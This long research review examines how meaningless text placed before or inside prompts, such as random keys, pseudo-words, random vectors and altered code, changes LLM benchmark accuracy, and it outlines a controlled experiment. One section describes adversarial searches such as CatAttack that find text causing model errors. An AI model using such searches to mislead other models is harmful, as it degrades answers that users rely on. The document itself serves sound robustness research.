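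Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks its most probable next token, reduces this noise but may not remove it. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of medical records, explains that parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and that a single changed token can then alter the rest of the reply. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measures how accuracy varies with these rounding differences across 12 hardware and software configurations, even when the model always picks the most probable token. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models in the medical records study, did not accept a temperature setting.

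Temperature 0 can also exaggerate the effect of a superficial change. If the correct answer, `"cdeab"`, is only slightly more probable than `"deabc"`, a tiny shift in probability can reverse their order and turn a model that is always right into one that is always wrong. Sampling repeatedly at a higher temperature shows how large the shift was.

Averaging over repeated runs lowers the floor but doesn't bring it to zero. INS is especially affected because it uses absolute values, so random increases and decreases add up instead of cancelling. With 100 questions at p = 0.5 and 20 runs in each condition, the difference between a question's two averages has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.25 / 20), or about 0.16, and an average absolute size of about 0.13. A key with no effect would therefore give an INS of about 13 points. WTD would be about 27 points because it selects the questions where chance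 lowered accuracy the most.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the floor by resampling answers to the plain prompt, which has no added text. They have 20 such answers for each question. They draw a pretend plain group and ten pretend altered groups from these answers, with replacement, and compute INS and WTD as if the groups came from a real experiment. Any difference between the groups must be noise. They repeat this 1,000 times and subtract the average INS and WTD from the observed values. For GPT-5.5 on a set of general-knowledge questions, the observed INS was 4.6 points and the floor was 2.2, so about half of the apparent instability was sampling noise.

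They describe the subtraction as a correction, not an unbiased estimate. It can remove too much, because noise doesn't simply add to a large real effect. If a key lowers p by 0.4, random error will make some estimates larger and others smaller, but the average will stay close to 0.4, so subtracting a floor of 0.13 would understate the change.

They also estimate WTD without subtraction. They split the runs for each question into two halves, use one half to find the worst-affected 10% of questions, and measure the loss on those questions in the other half. Questions that did badly in the first half only by chance should, on average, recover in the second. For GPT-5.5 on the same questions, this method gave a WTD of 12.0 points, compared with 10.0 by subtraction.

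### A direct test of prepended keys

These tools are enough to design the missing experiment on how random keys affect reasoning about code. It would use the 800 CRUXEval functions and add text to the prompt in the following ways.

| Condition | Added text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No key, first batch | None | Baseline |
| No key, second batch | None | Direct check on the noise floor |
| Short key | 4 random hexadecimal characters | Effect of key length |
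| Medium key | 16 random hexadecimal characters | Main comparison |
| Long key | 256 random hexadecimal characters | Effect of key length |
| Label | `Ticket PAY-4821`, with a random number each time | Readable text against random text |
| Sentence | An ordinary sentence with as many tokens as the medium key | Randomness against added length |
| Key after the code | The medium key, moved below the program | Effect of position |

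The sentence has to match the key in tokens, not characters. The 16-character key shown earlier is at least eleven tokens long under the GPT-4o pattern, about the same as "The library closes early on Fridays during the summer holidays." If this sentence and the key had the same effect, the key's randomness would probably not be the cause.

Most language models process each token using only the text up to that point. A key above the program can therefore affect how the model processes every line of code, while a key below it can affect only what follows. CRUXEval's prompt marks the missing value with `??` and closes the program with a tag, so the key can go after the tag without interrupting the assertion.

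The second batch without a key is useful because resampling the first batch estimates the floor but can't reveal a change in the model or its servers halfway through the experiment. The tester should also send the requests for all conditions in random order, since otherwise such a change could look like an effect of the keys. Where the provider allows it, the tester should turn off prompt caching, which would work for the plain prompts but not for those that open with a fresh key. This might cause small numerical differences.

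Each run should have a newly generated key. Mahmud and colleagues followed the same principle when they ran each coding agent 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 random variants. Suppose that p varies between keys with variance v, and that the remaining randomness in a single run has variance w. With R runs spread evenly over k keys, the variance of the average is

v/k + w/R.

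For a fixed number of runs, this is smallest when every run has its own key (k = R). But one run per key can't show whether a particular key is unusually harmful. Strict invariance requires every key to be harmless, so a smaller follow-up could take 100 questions and run each of ten keys 20 times.

With 20 runs per question, the eight conditions require 128,000 replies from each model. Even in the worst case, where the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the 95% margin of error for the accuracy change would be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 4.9 points for a single run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports similar gains in precision on HumanEval, a set of 164 code-writing exercises. There, a difference between two models typically has to reach 11 points to be significant if the tester ignores that both answered the same questions.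 Pairing the answers by question and averaging over repeated runs lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

The margin of 1.1 points covers only the randomness of the replies. Wang distinguishes this from data noise, which comes from the particular set of questions used and which more runs can't reduce. The margin needs to include data noise only if the claim extends beyond these 800 functions to code reasoning in general.

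Results for single questions would be much less certain. Mahmud and colleagues found that with 20 runs per condition, only changes of about 25 points or more on a task could be distinguished from zero. Testing 800 questions separately at the 5% level could also produce up to about 40 false positives. A tester who wants to identify which questions the keys affect should therefore pick candidates from one set of runs and confirm them on another.

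The reasoning setting has to be the same in every condition, with direct answers and chain of thought tested in separate experiments. Limits on reply length can also affect measured accuracy. Lam and colleagues allowed 200 tokens for a direct answer, which is plenty for one like `"cdeab"`. But a model that first speculated about the key's purpose could run out of tokens and fail a question it would otherwise have answered correctly.

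The tester should sort replies into right, wrong and unreadable, and report the unreadable ones separately for each condition. Reading a sample of the unreadable replies by hand would show whether the key disrupted the reasoning or only the format. The tester should also decide in advance how to score replies that give several answers. Accepting only the first complete assertion would avoid rewarding a model for hedging.

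Finally, the experiment needs a few questions whose answers should change, such as the rotation function with its halves swapped, to catch a model that gives the same answer even when a change to the code matters.

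## Experiments that put meaningless text before a question

The closest work to the missing experiment on prepended keys and code reasoning is a personal blog post, *Randomness in Language Models* (2025), which put random strings in front of code-writing exercises. The author wanted a substitute for sampling. A model that always picks its most probable next token might still give varied replies if each run opens with a different string, such as `<ask289a12>`.

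In the main coding test, the author put a five-character string before each HumanEval exercise and compared three models. Accuracy was slightly higher with the string, which affected larger models less. The results appear only as charts, and HumanEval has just 164 exercises, so two more correct programs would raise a score by 1.2 percentage points. Strings also improved the scores of two of Google's Gemma 3 models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but lowered their scores on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The author concluded that the method was a bad idea, particularly for reasoning. The post is weak evidence either way because it gives no noise floor for any of these comparisons.

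*Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems* is also not a direct test. It used UUIDs as variable names inside the exercise to see whether the model would change its program to match, not whether the program was correct.

The best evidence on text placed before a question therefore comes from a study outside programming, Zhang and colleagues' *The Illusion of Robustness*, which examines pseudo-words.

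### Pseudo-words before general questions

Zhang and colleagues used four benchmarks. They sampled 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro, SimpleQA Verified and Humanity's Last Exam, and used 190 from GPQA. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with up to ten options each. SimpleQA Verified has questions about single facts, such as which team came second in a Champions League group.

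The added text comes from a list of 10,000 pseudo-words, such as `grfogdm` and `cfkywa`, with real English words filtered out. These strings share almost nothing with the wording of the question or the answer, whereas real words might have supplied a hint or a plausible distraction by chance.

Average accuracy changed little for most models. GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by 0.0 points on MMLU-Pro, −0.9 on GPQA, −0.2 on Humanity's Last Exam and −0.7 on SimpleQA. But its chance of answering correctly fell by an average of 19.7 points on the worst-affected tenth of MMLU-Pro questions and 22.7 points on the worst-affected tenth of GPQA questions. This average loss is called WTD, and the average absolute change over all questions is called INS. The table gives both for four other models, in percentage points, with the noise floor subtracted.

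| Model | INS, MMLU-Pro | WTD, MMLU-Pro | INS, GPQA | WTD, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 4.9 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 26.2 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8.4 | 47.3 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.9 | 17.6 | 13.6 | 21.6 |

Mistral Large 3 had the largest WTD in the study. On a question in the worst tenth, its chance of answering correctly fell by about half if it started near 100%. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the four models, but greater accuracy doesn't explain its advantage over GPT-5.4. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 81.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 80.2%.

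The harm was often concentrated in a small share of questions. On MMLU-Pro, the worst tenth of questions contributed about 4.7 of Mistral Large 3's 8.4 points of INS and about 2.6 of GPT-5.4's 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest INS in the study, 13.6 points on GPQA, but the worst tenth contributed only about 2.2 of them. The rest must have come from gains, or from smaller losses spread over many questions.

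On the other two benchmarks, the split-run method gives a WTD between 3.8 points (OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on Humanity's Last Exam) and 58.0 points (Mistral Large 3 on SimpleQA). So nonsense text can affect whether a model recalls a fact, as well as how it answers questions that need several steps. For example, GPT-5.4 correctly named Liverpool as the runner-up in its Champions League group, but named Napoli when pseudo-words came before the question.

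### Ten tokens instead of ten thousand

The results above used the default text length of 10,000 tokens, far longer than any ordinary key. Zhang and colleagues also tried 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens. The 10-token texts, perhaps three or four pseudo-words each, are about as long in tokens as the 16-character hexadecimal key shown earlier, and they are the closest published test to a prepended key.

Even ten tokens produced what Zhang and colleagues call nontrivial INS and WTD. Longer contexts generally had larger effects, but GPT-5.5's WTD stopped growing at 100 tokens and GPT-5.4's at 1,000. A 256-character key would take up well over 100 tokens, so it might affect GPT-5.5 nearly as much as a longer text would. The values in the table are probably too high for a 16-character key.

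The kinds of mistakes were also similar at both ends of the range. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify the errors by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. With ten tokens of pseudo-words, around 60% of GPT-5.4's new errors were wrong calculations, roughly the same share as with 10,000 tokens. This category covers arithmetic slips, miscounts and cases where the model worked out the right answer but chose the wrong option.

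One of these errors came on the question "Compute 22 / 2 + 9", where option A was 19 and option H was 20. GPT-5.4 opened with "A. 19" both with and without the pseudo-words, so they didn't cause the initial error. Without them, the model went on to calculate 11 + 9 = 20 and switched to H, but with them it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and kept its answer.

Other kinds of irrelevant text had comparable effects. Zhang and colleagues tried random tokens from the model's vocabulary, unrelated web pages, and 20 solved questions from the same benchmark. The solved questions produced the highest INS on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, possibly because they looked most like the real task. Pseudo-words produced the highest WTD on MMLU-Pro but the lowest on SimpleQA. It is hard to predict from these results whether a random key or a readable label does more harm, and the answer may well depend on the benchmark.

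Earlier studies mostly used readable distractions. In 2023, Shi, Chen and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* that irrelevant information could substantially lower accuracy on arithmetic problems. In 2025, Yang, Huang and colleagues introduced a controlled benchmark of distracting context for mathematical reasoning. An extra sentence about someone's savings could plausibly be relevant to a problem about money, unlike a meaningless string such as `grfogdm`.

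### Which questions change

The added text made some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. One question asked which of ten letters was a vowel without a vertical axis of symmetry. Without added text, GPT-5.4 chose Z, which has no such axis but isn't a vowel. With pseudo-words in front, it correctly chose E. A study that counted only the answers that became wrong would overstate the harm.

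For a given model, the meaningless text affected largely the same questions across runs. Zhang and colleagues split each model's runs into two random halves, measured the change on every question in each half, and correlated the two sets of changes. The average correlation was 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, 0.62 on GPQA, 0.60 on SimpleQA and 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam. Pure sampling noise would have produced correlations close to zero.

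The correlations between different models, however, were near zero. Noise alone can't explain this, since a true correlation of 0.30 on MMLU-Pro would still have appeared as at least 0.22. A question that GPT-5.4 gets wrong after a string of pseudo-words is therefore no more likely than others to cause errors in Mistral Large 3. A list of fragile questions compiled with one model can't be expected to apply to another.

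The type of text mattered less than the choice of model. Within one model, changes under different kinds of context had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. The correlation was 0.70 on smaller models that Zhang and colleagues ran themselves, where they could read the probability of the correct option directly instead of estimating it from samples. A question that is sensitive to pseudo-words is therefore somewhat more likely to be sensitive to web pages too. This gives some reason to expect that pseudo-words and hexadecimal keys affect some of the same questions, since they look more alike than pseudo-words and web pages do.

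The changes also tended to be larger where the model was already unsure. For GPT-5.4, the size of the change correlated at 0.21 with p(1 − p), a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the model gets a question right half the time. Zhang and colleagues estimate that noise in both quantities limited the correlation they could have observed to about 0.43.

The probability scale could have produced this correlation, because a probability of 0.5 has more room to move than one of 0.99. To check, they repeated the analysis in log-odds, which removes most of this effect, and again found a correlation of 0.21. They also simulated a model in which the added text shifted every question by the same amount in log-odds, and the correlation stayed between −0.02 and 0.04. Uncertainty did not predict whether a question would become easier or harder.

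### What reasoning does to the effect

In the main experiments, the models had to give an answer "along with a brief explanation", so they weren't strictly answering directly. GPT-4.1's replies on MMLU-Pro averaged about 300 tokens. But as the 22 / 2 + 9 example shows, a model can state its answer before explaining it, and then the explanation can't improve the answer unless the model revises it.

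Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step made it much steadier on most benchmarks.

| Benchmark | INS, default | INS, chain of thought | WTD, default | WTD, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3 | 1.3 | 19.7 | 6.4 |
| GPQA | 5.6 | 2.3 | 22.7 | 3.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| SimpleQA | 3.1 | 1.7 | 11.8 | 7.6 |

The improvement was smaller on SimpleQA than on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, as one would expect, since working through steps can expose an arithmetic error but helps less when the model recalls a fact incorrectly. The results on Humanity's Last Exam provide little evidence here because GPT-4.1 answered so few of its questions correctly under either prompt.

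Models with a built-in reasoning setting behaved similarly. When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low, its INS and WTD fell sharply and came close to GPT-5.5's. Raising effort from medium to high, however, did not reduce WTD for either model. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made almost no new calculation errors, but it still sometimes applied the wrong rule or answered a different question from the one asked.

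The pseudo-words could also change how much a model reasoned. At high effort, gpt-oss-120b's average reasoning length fell by a fifth, from 2,041 tokens on the plain questions to 1,631 with pseudo-words. GPT-5.4's rose from 486 tokens to 536. But the average accuracy of both models changed by less than half a point.

### How the instability develops in training

More capable models are not necessarily less affected by meaningless text. Zhang and colleagues tested Olmo 3 7B at different points in its training, using copies released by its developers. The questions came from MMLU, the four-option predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and each was preceded by 1,000 tokens of pseudo-words.

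During pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, the model gradually became more sensitive to the added text as it got better at the questions. During midtraining, the next stage, which uses more selective data, INS and WTD rose sharply at first, then settled at lower values while accuracy kept improving. Fine-tuning on example conversations then changed accuracy only modestly but made the model substantially less stable. Training on preferences between pairs of replies increased both accuracy and instability.

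Final training also raised both accuracy and WTD in two other model families. Google's Gemma 4 12B rose from 58.5% to 78.5% accuracy, and its WTD rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B gained little accuracy, going from 72.5% to 73.8%, but its WTD rose from 13.7 to 21.3 points. The pseudo-words usually changed average accuracy very little, but they lowered the finished Qwen model's accuracy by 4.5 points.

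The final training also changed which questions were fragile. The correlation of question-level changes between the base and finished versions of Gemma was only 0.01. Results from one version of a model may therefore be of little use for predicting which questions will go wrong in the next, even if overall instability is similar.

The type of training data may matter as well. When the same partly trained copy of Olmo 3 was midtrained on mathematics, code and worked reasoning, its WTD was 16.1 points, compared with 20.0 when it was midtrained on question-and-answer data. Accuracy was similar, at 43.1% and 44.9%. The developers' final mixture, which balanced the two kinds of data more evenly, had the highest WTD, at 22.1, so these results don't show that code makes models steadier. With one training run per mixture, the differences could have other causes.

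### Text chosen because it works

Some of the most striking results on irrelevant text come from studies that searched for text that causes errors. The best known is probably *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), which used a method called CatAttack to find sentences that lead models to make mistakes in mathematics.

The experiment started with 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 had answered correctly. A second model proposed additions to each problem and revised them up to 20 times until DeepSeek V3 gave a wrong answer, which happened for 574 problems. DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, answered 114 of these altered problems incorrectly. Manual checks showed that only 60% of these had kept their original meaning, so some of the apparent failures were correct answers to a changed question.

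From the remaining cases, Rajeev and colleagues chose three sentences that could follow any problem. One was advice to save at least 20% of earnings, another was a statement that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the third was a question about whether the answer could be around 175. On 225 new problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%.

That threefold increase overstates the effect of the added sentences, because a problem counts as a failure if any of the three sentences produced a wrong answer, which gives the model three chances to fail. If the model fails 1.5% of single attempts, three independent attempts at the unaltered problem would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. Errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, so the true figure would be lower, but the fair comparison is still with three attempts at the unaltered problem, not one.

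The results for single sentences are more useful. In the order Rajeev and colleagues list them, the sentences multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. The fact about cats, the only one that is plainly irrelevant to every problem, made no difference to R1, although they say in their abstract that it more than doubles the chance of an error. It multiplied the error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs by 1.24. The other two sentences are poor models for a random key, because the question about 175 suggests an answer, much like the false comment in the rotation function, and the advice to save 20% could be mistaken for a condition in a problem about money.

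In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for irrelevant instructions that raise accuracy rather than lower it. They had a model write 24 instructions built around personas, rituals or styles, and filtered out any that used vocabulary from the task. They kept the best five, had the model write 24 variations on them, and repeated this twice more. They then chose the winner on a separate set of questions and scored it on another.

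For Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model tested, the winning instructions averaged 73.2% accuracy over seven benchmarks. The best standard prompt averaged 60.1%, and a method that tunes relevant instructions for each benchmark averaged 68.0%. For each of the three smaller models, the winning instructions averaged slightly below the best alternative, for example 57.8% against 58.1% for Olmo 3 7B.

One variation, closer to a prepended key, used instructions made up mostly of digits, punctuation and strings of consonants, with a little English to specify the form of the answer. Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% on GPQA with the best gibberish, 54.4% with readable irrelevant instructions and 41.1% with the best standard prompt. The two smallest models did worse with gibberish than with their best standard prompts. Judging by the scores, the GPQA test probably had only 90 questions, so each one counts for 1.1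 points.

It isn't clear that the meaningless text improved the models' answers, because Batorski and colleagues compared their prompts with other instructions, not with the question alone. Some of those instructions did surprisingly badly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B scored between 47% and 83% with the standard prompts but 92% with an irrelevant one. Part of the gap could come from the form or length of the replies.

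A transfer test supports the same conclusion. Olmo 3 7B's accuracy on GSM8K was 89.7% with an instruction chosen for the model on that benchmark, but 14.2% with one chosen for it on medical multiple-choice questions. The model could presumably still do the arithmetic, but it may, for instance, have given an option letter where the problem needed a number.

### Why the best of many strings is a poor guide to a random one

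The search in *Spurious Prompts* could try up to 96 candidates per benchmark. Suppose that 96 strings have no effect, and that a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. Chance alone would give each string's score a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and the best of the 96 would score about 81% on average. That string would appear to raise accuracy by 11 points, but its expected score on new questions would still be 70%.

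Batorski and colleagues avoided this mistake by scoring the best string on questions not used in the search. But even if that string's effect were real, it would not be typical of other strings. If strings changed accuracy by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 96 would raise it by about 5 points and the worst would lower it by the same amount. A randomly chosen string would be as likely to lower accuracy as to raise it, usually by less than 2 points.

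Experiments that search for harmful or helpful strings show that such strings exist, which matters when somebody, such as an attacker, can choose the text. They don't estimate the effect of a random key, because a web service doesn't try 96 request IDs and keep the most damaging one. To estimate that effect, an experimenter has to draw keys at random and average over all of them, including those that have little effect.

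*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) tested prefixes made of vectors instead of text. These vectors are the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens before processing them. Trained prefixes could push Qwen3.6 towards a particular judgement on logic problems, such as calling an argument invalid. As a control, the study drew 1,000 random prefixes of the same magnitude for each kind of judgement and selected the strongest. Even these carried over to new forms of the problems much less well than the trained prefixes did.

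### Meaningless insertions that help

Random additions can also raise a model's score, even when no one searches for ones that work well. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) tested random soft prompts, which are short sequences of random vectors inserted before or after the question. The vectors have the same overall mean and spread as those of real tokens but don't correspond to any word, and the experimenters drew new ones for each run.

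Two of the benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, involved writing code. Each adds tests to an existing set of short programming exercises. The figures below are the percentages of exercises solved.

| Model and benchmark | No added vectors | Vectors before the question | Vectors after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, HumanEval+ | 45.7 | 51.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MBPP+ | 48.1 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
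| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval+ | 71.3 | 73.8 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MBPP+ | 65.6 | 67.7 | 69.9 |

All eight comparisons favour the random vectors, which is more than one would expect from noise in a single benchmark, but they probably overstate the benefit. The experimenters tried 10, 15 and 20 vectors for each model and benchmark and reported results for the length they selected, so some of the gain may come from that selection. The score without added vectors also comes from a single run in which the model always picked its most probable token.

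In other tests, putting the vectors before the question sometimes lowered accuracy. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, fell from 85.8% to 76.3% on GSM8K. On multiple-choice questions, the two Qwen models in the table mostly scored about the same with and without the vectors.

The largest gains came when the experimenters gave a model a prompt format it hadn't been trained on. In this format, putting random vectors before the question raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's GSM8K score from 37.5% to 66.1%. The unfamiliar format had apparently suppressed an ability the model already had, and the vectors happened to restore some of it. A prepended key could in principle do the same for a badly formatted code question, but that would be a reason to distrust the original format, not to start adding keys.

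Random vectors also helped a model find at least one correct answer in several tries. With 16 samples per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct solved 20.0% of the 2024 AIME problems at least once without random vectors, and 36.7% when each sample had its own. This fits the pseudo-word experiments, where results changed in both directions. If each addition makes some problems easier and others harder, trying many different additions gives the model more chances to solve any one problem, even if its average accuracy stays the same.

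Another result in *From Noise to Diversity* calls for caution for the same reason. The experimenters collected 32,737 problems that a model had solved at most once in four attempts without random vectors. In eight new attempts at each problem, the model solved 23.8% of them at least once without the vectors and 49.7% with them. But this selection would have removed most problems that the model could solve without the vectors but not with them, so some of the gain would appear even if the vectors helped as much as they hurt overall.

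Actual tokens can also help. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* that repeating a meaningless token could improve performance if they carefully tuned the number of repetitions. That tuning is again a form of search, so the result is a poor guide to the effect of a key of arbitrary length.

### How far this applies to code

The pseudo-word experiments tested knowledge, science and mathematics, and most of their results have no direct counterpart in code reasoning. Naming the right football team requires recalling a fact, whereas CRUXEval's programs contain nearly everything needed to answer. MMLU-Pro includes occasional questions on code, and one of the solved questions that Zhang and colleagues used as context asks what Python prints for `b[::2]`, every second element of a list. But their scores cover whole benchmarks, so a few such questions would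 hardly affect them.

The calculation errors are the most relevant to code reasoning, because working out `f("abcde", 2)` also means carrying out a short procedure without a slip. Such procedures accounted for most of GPT-5.4's new mistakes, even with ten tokens of pseudo-words. When a model answers directly, output prediction might therefore be at least as sensitive to meaningless text as general questions are. The results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 suggest that much of this sensitivity would disappear if the model wrote out each slice first.

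The added text also differs, since pseudo-words contain only letters, while most characters in a random hexadecimal key are digits. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that models become more likely to produce tokens that have already appeared in the prompt, relevant or not. A key containing `07` or `441` could conceivably interfere with a program that returns a number, in a way that `grfogdm` would not. An experiment could test this by comparing hexadecimal keys with letter-only keys of the same token length, separately for functions that return numbers and functions that return text.

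If a key affected GPT-5.5 on CRUXEval as much as 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words affected it on MMLU-Pro, then by a rough calculation the worst-affected 80 of the 800 functions would lose 10 points each on average, or about eight correct answers per run in total. GPT-5.4 would lose about 21 correct answers. A 16-character key would probably have a smaller effect than 10,000 tokens, and gains on other functions would offset some or all of the loss. Either loss would be easy to miss in a single run, since repeated sampling of unchanged prompts in CodeCrash produced the equivalent of 22 to 23 flips per 800 questions.

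## Output-prediction benchmarks rerun with altered programs and instructions

Research on output prediction has mostly altered the program itself, whereas the pseudo-word experiments changed only the text before each question. In CodeCrash, Lam and colleagues altered the programs in all 1,279 output-prediction questions from CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench without changing what the programs return. They then tested 17 models, mostly from 2024, on the original and altered versions, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

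When the models answered directly, the changes lowered their accuracy by an average of 23.2% in relative terms, a drop of about 13 percentage points from about 57% on the unaltered questions. Three of the four conditions in this average add false statements to the program, and the fourth combines three other changes. Because the average describes heavily altered programs, the separate results are a better guide to the effect of one harmless change.

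### Seven versions of one function

One LiveCodeBench question uses a function called `minimumCost`, which takes a string `s` and finds each place where neighbouring characters differ (`if s[i - 1] != s[i]`). At each such place, it counts the characters on either side and adds the smaller count to a running total. In the input `'0011'`, the only such place is in the middle, with two characters on each side, so the function returns 2. The table shows how CodeCrash altered such functions and the average change in accuracy across the 17 models, in percentage points. This breakdown comes from an earlier draft by Lam and colleagues, but the overall averages in that draft are almost the same as the final ones.

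| Change | Example | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `minimumCost` becomes `f`, and `s` becomes `Var_1` | −2.4 | −8.2 |
| Rewritten conditions | `if _ := (s[i - 1] != s[i],)[0]:` | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Dead code | `while False: TempVar1 = s` | −8.0 | −3.9 |
| All three together | | −13.2 | −15.5 |
| False comments | `# This step is redundant and can be ignored during execution.` | −12.0 | −16.0 |
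| False print statements | A similar sentence inside `print()` | −12.3 | −15.0 |
| False hint | `# The return value is 3` | −7.1 | −17.8 |

Rewriting the conditions made the code much harder to read but lowered scores by less than two points. Adding dead code lowered them more, at least on CRUXEval. The dead code included branches that never run, functions that would loop forever if called, and global variables with the same names as variables inside the function.

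One of those variables, `s = 59`, is the closest thing in CodeCrash to a prepended key. It is defined above the function and has no effect, because the function uses its own `s`. But recognizing that the line is irrelevant requires knowledge of how Python treats variables with the same name, whereas a key has nothing to do with the program. Lam and colleagues also don't report separate results for these lines.

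The combined condition lowered accuracy by slightly more than the sum of the drops from its individual changes, which is 11.8 points on CRUXEval and 14.0 on LiveCodeBench. So several small changes to a prompt may together lower accuracy noticeably, even if each has little effect.

### Why renaming cost more on LiveCodeBench

The gap between 2.4 and 8.2 points probably arises because renaming removes informative function names like `minimumCost` from LiveCodeBench, while CRUXEval has no such names to remove. Lam and colleagues give essentially the same explanation.

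The three most accurate models on the unaltered LiveCodeBench questions also lost the most accuracy from renaming, so part of their advantage apparently came from the original names. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 18.1 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16.8 and DeepSeek-V3 16.4, though none lost as many as three points on CRUXEval. GPT-4o lost 9.6 points and moved from fourth place to second.

The dead-code results also fit this account. Dead code lowered accuracy less on LiveCodeBench than on CRUXEval, and Lam and colleagues attribute this to the informative names, which remained in that condition.

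However, the two benchmarks differ in more than the names used in their programs. LiveCodeBench programs are more complex, and many of its questions share a problem, so trouble with a few problems could shift the average by several points. Renaming the functions and the variables separately would be a better test.

Sampling noise is less of a concern for most of these scores. Across the three runs of each direct-answer prompt, the standard deviation of the score was no more than half a point in 300 of 357 measurements. The main exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku on the renamed LiveCodeBench questions, with a standard deviation of 7.0 points. That model's apparent loss of 9.3 points could be largely due to chance.

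The CRUXEval figure is the more relevant of the two for prepended keys, because adding a key doesn't remove any names and so leaves the clue in `minimumCost` intact.

### Useless additions and false ones

Across both benchmarks, dead code lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 13.5 for false comments, 13.3 for false print statements and 11.1 for false hints. Unlike the dead code, the false additions contain claims about how the program behaves.

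Lam and colleagues had GPT-4o write the comments, then filtered them by hand to make sure they contradicted the code. One comment reads "This function maps any input directly to zero as part of its design." GPT-4o also wrote the hints, which gave a specific, plausible-looking wrong answer.

Models differed in whether false comments or false hints misled them more. On LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost only 7.1 points to the comments, which were crude, but 32.1 to the more believable hints. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 34.2 points to the comments and 12.9 to the hints.

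CodeCrash had no condition with true or irrelevant comments, so the loss from false comments includes any loss that those comments would also have caused. Still, the content of the added text seems to matter more than its presence. False hints were usually a single short comment, yet they lowered accuracy on LiveCodeBench by 17.8 points. Dead code lowered it by 3.9 points, even though it added more than a dozen lines to `minimumCost`.

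In the reverse task, input prediction, false comments raised accuracy by 4.2% in relative terms and false print statements raised it by 1.1%. These gains suggest that extra text is not harmful in itself. Lam and colleagues think the false messages encouraged models to skip parts of the code and settle on simpler inputs that happened to work. Hints that named a wrong input, however, lowered accuracy by 20.0%.

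A random key contains no claim, so it belongs with the useless additions. CodeCrash's larger losses, and the 23.2% average that depends on them, therefore probably overstate how much a key would lower accuracy.

### Written steps and extra reasoning

With chain of thought, the average loss in the final version of CodeCrash fell from 23.2% to 13.8%. The draft gives the relative loss for each condition:

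| Change | Direct answers | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Three structural changes together | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| False comments | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| False print statements | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| False hint | 19.7% | 6.2% |

Writing out the steps helped most with false hints, presumably because a model that has traced a function and got 2 has good reason to reject a comment that gives 3. It helped least with print statements. These run with the program, so models included them in their traces and then tended to rely on their content.

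The benefit also depended on the model. GPT-4o's average loss fell from about 18% to 4%, but Qwen2.5-14B's fell only from 30% to 27%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's rose slightly. The chain-of-thought results come from one reply per question, so small differences between models mean little.

Lam and colleagues also told three models to ignore comments and anything else that wasn't code. When the models answered directly on LiveCodeBench, the instruction changed accuracy by about two points at most. With chain of thought, it raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on programs with false comments from 70.2% to 82.1%, still below the 92.1% the model scored without comments. An instruction to disregard a ticket number or key might have similarly limited success, although such text should be easier to disregard.

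Accuracy changed far less for models trained to reason at length before answering. The table shows the change in their LiveCodeBench accuracy, in percentage points, and their average number of reasoning tokens.

| Model | Tokens, unaltered | Accuracy, structural changes | Tokens, structural changes | Accuracy, false hint | Tokens, false hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 240 | −0.6 | 543 | −19.6 | 330 |
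| o3-mini, high effort | 1,084 | −0.2 | 2,632 | −28.4 | 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 906 | −1.3 | 1,618 | −0.6 | 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 1,518 | −0.2 | 2,488 | −1.0 | 3,713 |

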